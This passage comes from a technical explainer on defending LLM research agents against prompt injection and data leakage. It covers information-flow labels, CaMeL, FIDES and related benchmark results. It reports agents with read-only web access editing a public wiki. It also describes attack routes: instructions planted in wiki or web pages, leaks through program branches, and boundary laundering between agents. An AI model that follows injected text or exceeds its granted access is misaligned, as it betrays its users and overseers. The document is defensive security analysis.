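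| Data labels | Text never goes to a recipient whom the policy excludes | False text with a correct label |

A list of allowed destinations does not stop sensitive data from leaking to a destination on the list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a firm that allows email, where an injected prompt can still make the system send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A search engine has the same weakness, because it has to be on the list and any query to it can contain sensitive data such as a contract date.

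Human approval falls between the two groups because code makes the action wait, but a person, who is often tired, decides whether it proceeds. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. One purpose of data labels is to reduce the number of these requests.

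### How labels combine

Information-flow control labels every piece of data, carries the labels along as the system uses the data, and checks them before any action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language-model agents with two labels. One marks whether a text is trusted, and the other lists the people or organisations allowed to read it.

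When a model reads several texts, software can't reliably tell which of them shaped the output, so it assumes that all of them did. Write $i$ for the trust label and $R$ for the set of readers. Text based on two sources then has the label

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is trusted only if both sources are. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A single untrusted sentence makes the whole summary untrusted. Labels therefore only get stricter as a model reads more, unless somebody deliberately relaxes them.

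Costa and colleagues also describe a finer trust label that lists everyone who could have written a text. When texts are combined, their lists are merged. This label would suit a company wiki because it distinguishes "any employee" from "anyone on the internet".

Before a tool runs, the code can check two rules:

- Integrity: the agent may take an action with consequences only if everything behind the decision is trusted.
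- Confidentiality: the agent may send data only to recipients who are all in the data's set of readers.

An operator may require outgoing data to satisfy both rules or either one. The second option, called robust declassification, lets private data leave only when no untrusted text could have prompted the agent to send it.

### The supplier question, up to the blocked query

A web search sends data, even when the tool is read-only. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which agents from OpenAI had read-only web access and still edited a wiki open to the public.

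The table shows the planner's history through the supplier example. It labels the question trusted and public, which is Costa and colleagues' default for user messages, although this firm might prefer a stricter label.

| Step | Text that arrives | Its label | The history's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's question | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| 2 | Three contracts | Trusted, contract readers | Trusted, contract readers |
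| 3 | Wiki notes on Alder and Birch | Untrusted, all staff | Untrusted, contract readers |

The planner now writes the query "Cedar backup storage data breach since January 2025", which inherits the history's label. The query fails the confidentiality rule because the search company is not allowed to read the contracts, and it fails the integrity rule because any employee could have written the wiki notes. Whichever policy the firm chose, the code must block the query or ask the employee to approve it.

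The order of the steps matters. If the planner had searched the web immediately after step 2, the search would have met the integrity rule, and a policy that requires only one of the two rules to be met would have let the contract date out. That policy stops outsiders from steering private data out of the firm, but it doesn't prevent the planner from disclosing data by accident. A firm that wants to keep its contract dates secret has to enforce the confidentiality rule every time and accept more interruptions.

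Instead of approving the query, the employee could endorse the wiki notes, which would relabel them as trusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let users endorse untrusted data this way in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. In their example, one endorsement of an email containing ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. Endorsing the wiki notes would make the history trusted again, but the employee would be vouching for notes they hadn't checked in order to let a search through. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a matching shortcut for secrecy because whether private data may leave depends too much on the situation. They prefer to ask about each call, which seems right for web queries.

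Labels also restrict more than necessary, because they depend on what the model has read, regardless of what it writes. After step 2, even a query about tomorrow's weather would carry the contract readers' label.

The same labels help with caches and memory. Before reusing the answer about Cedar, a cache can check whether the answer's label allows the new reader to see it. Kim and colleagues store labels with each file so that the labels persist into later sessions. An assistant's memory could do the same, so that the saved note about Cedar would still be labelled untrusted three months later.

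### Fixing the plan before the reading starts

In the run above, one wiki note made everything after it untrusted. Designers can avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that follow the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

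| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never reads their results | Very little, but the agent can't answer from documents either |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents that those calls pass along |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | Get the planted document misclassified |
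| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only as named variables, which a second model without tools reads | Corrupt the contents of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads anything untrusted | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Plant instructions in documents, since the pattern targets malicious users |

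CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system that writes code first. For the supplier question, the program might look like this:

```
contracts = search(contracts_index, "backup-storage contracts")
for c in contracts:
    name, start = extract(c, "supplier name, start date")
    notes  = search(wiki, name + " data breach")
    breach = extract(notes, "date of latest breach, or none")
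    if breach is none:
        pages  = search(web, name + " data breach")
        breach = extract(pages, "date of latest breach, or none")
    report(name, start, breach)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system built on CaMeL in which a privileged model reads the user's question and writes a program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model with no tools extracts values, and the interpreter tags each one with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

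An instruction hidden in a wiki page reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause that model to produce a wrong date, but it can't add a line to the program. The program keeps the contract date out of the web query, but the variable `name` still has the contract readers' tag. Under a strict policy, somebody must therefore decide whether the search company may learn about Cedar.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is less rigid. Its planner works step by step and reads any data whose label is no stricter than that of its history. The system stores data with stricter labels in variables. The planner can open a variable, but its history then takes on the stricter label, which rules out some later actions. The planner can also have an isolated model answer a question about the variable in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit,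 which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

Both designs can leak information through which branch the program takes. In the program above, a web search for Cedar reveals that the wiki listed no breach. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show how an attacker can exploit this kind of leak. Injected text makes the quarantined model's answer depend on a private fact, the answer determines the branch, and an observer infers the fact from what the system does next. Tags that track only the flow of data don't capture this leak. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in FIDES and argue that closing it would block too many useful actions.

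### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office-style tasks with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. The last column gives the simple average across the benchmark's four environments in runs without attacks.

| Planner | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
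| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks account for the zeros, and FIDES recovers some of the usefulness lost to those checks. The paper emphasises that FIDES scores 8 points higher than an ordinary planner with the same checks, but an operator who currently has no checks would see a loss of 34 points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the lead over the ordinary planner grew to 16 points.

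Two details make the zeros less reassuring for retrieval. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, so no attack could be mislabelled as trusted. They also discounted some of the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, partly because the attack had changed only the text of a result and not the agent's actions. That is reasonable for an agent that sends payments, but changed text is the main harm in a system that produces answers.

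*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping task performance comparable. That description of performance is too favourable, because Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30% on the same benchmark. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL again with five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. On a set of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

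Peters-Gill and colleagues tested security with a version of AgentDojo that splits each task between a coordinating agent and specialised sub-agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks rather than immunity to better ones.

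The remaining 0.2% is due to a flaw that would affect a pipeline with one sub-agent per supplier. Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the coordinator pasted retrieved text into its message to a sub-agent, which treated the message as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it. All these tests ran with CaMeL's data policies switched off, so the results cover hijacked actions but not leaks.

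PRUDENTIA, a 2026 system by Kolluri and colleagues, tries to recover more of the lost usefulness by telling the FIDES planner which policies apply, so that the planner can avoid unnecessary reading just before an important action. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions.

FLOWSH, by Kim and colleagues, applies labels to an agent that runs commands on a computer. In their motivating example, which closely resembles the supplier question, a user wants related work from the web compared with a confidential design document. They ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol, and the results depended almost entirely on what each task had to read.

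| What the task must read | Completed, with approvals | Completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted data, public or private | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted but public data | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The supplier question belongs in the last row. An automated pipeline with nobody to ask would fail on most questions of this kind, and a pipeline with a person available would interrupt that person about two and a half times per completed task. The results in the middle column are based on a perfect approver, who denied every call that an attack had influenced and allowed all others. Real users who approve 93% of requests would not do as well.

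The security result is stronger than those from AgentDojo because Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model as soon as it read a planted text, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist. Without approvals, all 51 attacks succeeded against an unrestricted agent, and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. With FLOWSH, the office tasks took about 25% longer and used about 50% more tokens.

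### Can research follow a fixed plan?

Luo and colleagues doubt that these controls help a research agent much, because such an agent is valuable for changing its plan according to what it reads. They argue that systems like CaMeL and FIDES can protect actions with side effects outside the research, such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research itself.

Labels protect F5 as well as the sending of reports, since an outside search is also an action with a side effect, which is that it discloses the query.

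A plan made of fixed query texts couldn't include the search for Jørn Utzon, but a program can leave a slot for his name, as the supplier program does for each company's name. The documents then supply the missing value without changing which steps follow. The long account of Alder's lawsuit can't divert the supplier program, because no line of that program searches for court rulings. Staged attacks such as KidnapRAG should also be much less effective, because a planted page can fill a slot but can't add another search to the chain.

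For other questions, what to search for depends on what the system has already read, and there Luo and colleagues are right. In their example, a user wants the best portable power station. A program could collect criteria from buying guides and then look up each product's score on every criterion. But the invented stability index would be among those criteria, and the program would look it up too. Query anchoring and provenance tagging address this problem directly, with the limited success described earlier. Even office work often needs a flexible plan. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the right sequence of actions depended on the data in 5% of the workspace tasks but in about 43% of the banking and Slack ones. The share is presumably higher for open-ended research.

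One useful compromise between a fixed program and a free agent is for the operator to fix the sources and let the model write the queries. Code would make the pipeline search the contracts, the wiki and one search engine, in that order and up to a set number of times, while the planner would word each query after reading the earlier results. A planted page could influence a query but couldn't make the pipeline open an attacker's website, which blocks the route that Rall and colleagues used to extract a secret. However, the queries can still drift off the subject, and a query to the permitted search engine can still contain anything the planner has read.

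The operator can reduce the second problem by letting the planner word its own queries only for searches inside the firm. For web searches, code could accept a single template, "[company] data breach", and fill it only with a name from the contracts. An outsider's text could then influence only which of three names is sent out. But the planner couldn't follow leads such as a former company name under which the press reported the breach.

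A further compromise lets the planner choose each step from a short list of options. If it makes $r$ choices from $m$ options each time, an attacker who controlled every choice could select among $m^r$ paths, which is 81 for four choices from three options. The operator could list all 81 in advance and check that none leaks a contract.

As with a grader's labels, restricting an answer to a few options keeps out injected instructions, but the answer can still be false. "Did Cedar have a breach during its contract?" is a yes-or-no question, and the attacker only needs to make that answer wrong. The design patterns keep the false page from causing any other damage, but the employee may still renew with Cedar.

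### Four defences for a team of agents

Paul and Nandy tested several controls in combination on a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. They attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 attack texts for each. The table gives the share of attempts that made an agent exceed its role, for the two kinds of attack closest to retrieval.

| Defence | Instructions in tool results | Instructions passed between agents |
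|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| Checks on all text entering or leaving an agent | 9.5% | 31% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 38% | 24% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% |

The four defences together lowered the success rate across all 14 attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 4.2% figure doesn't quite match the paper's results by category, which average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

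No single defence covered both columns, which supports using several layers. Poisoned retrieval belongs in the left column, where most of the improvement came from the text checks. These include a trained classifier, which wrongly flagged 2.3% of texts. Anomaly detection also depends on a judgement about what is unusual. An adaptive attacker can therefore study about half of this "architectural" protection, and Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attack texts. Limiting tools by role guarantees that no wording can give the retrieval agent a tool it lacks, but it barely reduced attacks that stay within an agent's role.

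The 2.8% for signed messages is harder to explain. A signature identifies the agent that sent a message, but an agent that has already absorbed an injected instruction will sign the result like any other message. Paul and Nandy also used models from 2024 and counted role violations rather than false facts, so their count would probably have missed a changed breach date.

### The supplier pipeline, flow by flow

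Every control in the table below relies on correct labels and identities, so the software that assigns them belongs with the private indexes in the trusted computing base that Dehghantanha and Homayoun define. Their review compares retrieval without permission checks to a familiar web flaw, in which a visitor opens someone else's record by changing the record number in a request. The test for F2 checks retrieval for this flaw. Each test needs only harmless documents that the operator plants in a copy of the system.

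| Flow | What can go wrong | Enforceable control | Remaining risk | Test that would reveal failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: question to planner | A link supplies a prompt that the employee never wrote, or a user claims another identity | Take identity from the login session, and label text from links as untrusted | An authorised employee misuses their access | Open the assistant through a link with a prefilled question, and check its label in the log |
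| F2: sub-queries to retriever | A retry or a direct file lookup uses the service account | The index refuses any request without the user's identity | Wrong permissions on the original document | Ask as the trainee, and count the contracts returned by every call, including retries. The count should be zero |
| F3: passages to grader | A colleague's note about Birch is false or stale | Attach the source, editor and date to each passage, outside the text | An honest label on a wrong note | Change a date in a wiki note, and check that the answer names the wiki and the time of the edit |
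| F4: verdict to router | One relevant but false note cancels the web search | Code requires a second source before it clears any supplier | Both sources repeat the same error | Add a note that clears Cedar, and check that the pipeline still searches elsewhere |
| F5: query to outside search | The query reveals a contract date | Allow only the template with a company name, or ask the employee to approve the exact text | The search company learns the supplier's name, and employees approve out of habit | Give a test contract an unusual start date, and look for it in the outgoing queries |
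| F6: outside pages into the pipeline | A page contains a false date or an instruction | Label web text as untrusted, and let only a model without tools read it | The false date | Serve a test page that asks for an extra search, and check that none follows |
| F7: passages back to the planner | Text about one supplier uses up the search budget | Fix the steps before reading, with a separate share of searches for each supplier | Planted values in the slots, and invented criteria in open-ended questions | Add a long, true account of Alder's lawsuit, and check that the pipeline still searches for Cedar |
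| F8: passages to the answering model | The model adopts a false date or overlooks a conflict | Extract each source's dates separately, and let code compare them and list the sources | Every available source is wrong | Give two sources different breach dates, and check that the answer shows both |
| F9: answers to users, logs, caches and memory | The trainee receives a cached contract date, or a saved error outlives its correction | Store labels and sources with every copy, check the reader each time, and load no outside images | People copy answers into emails, where no label follows | Repeat the question as the trainee. Then correct a source, and check that the system withdraws notes based on it |
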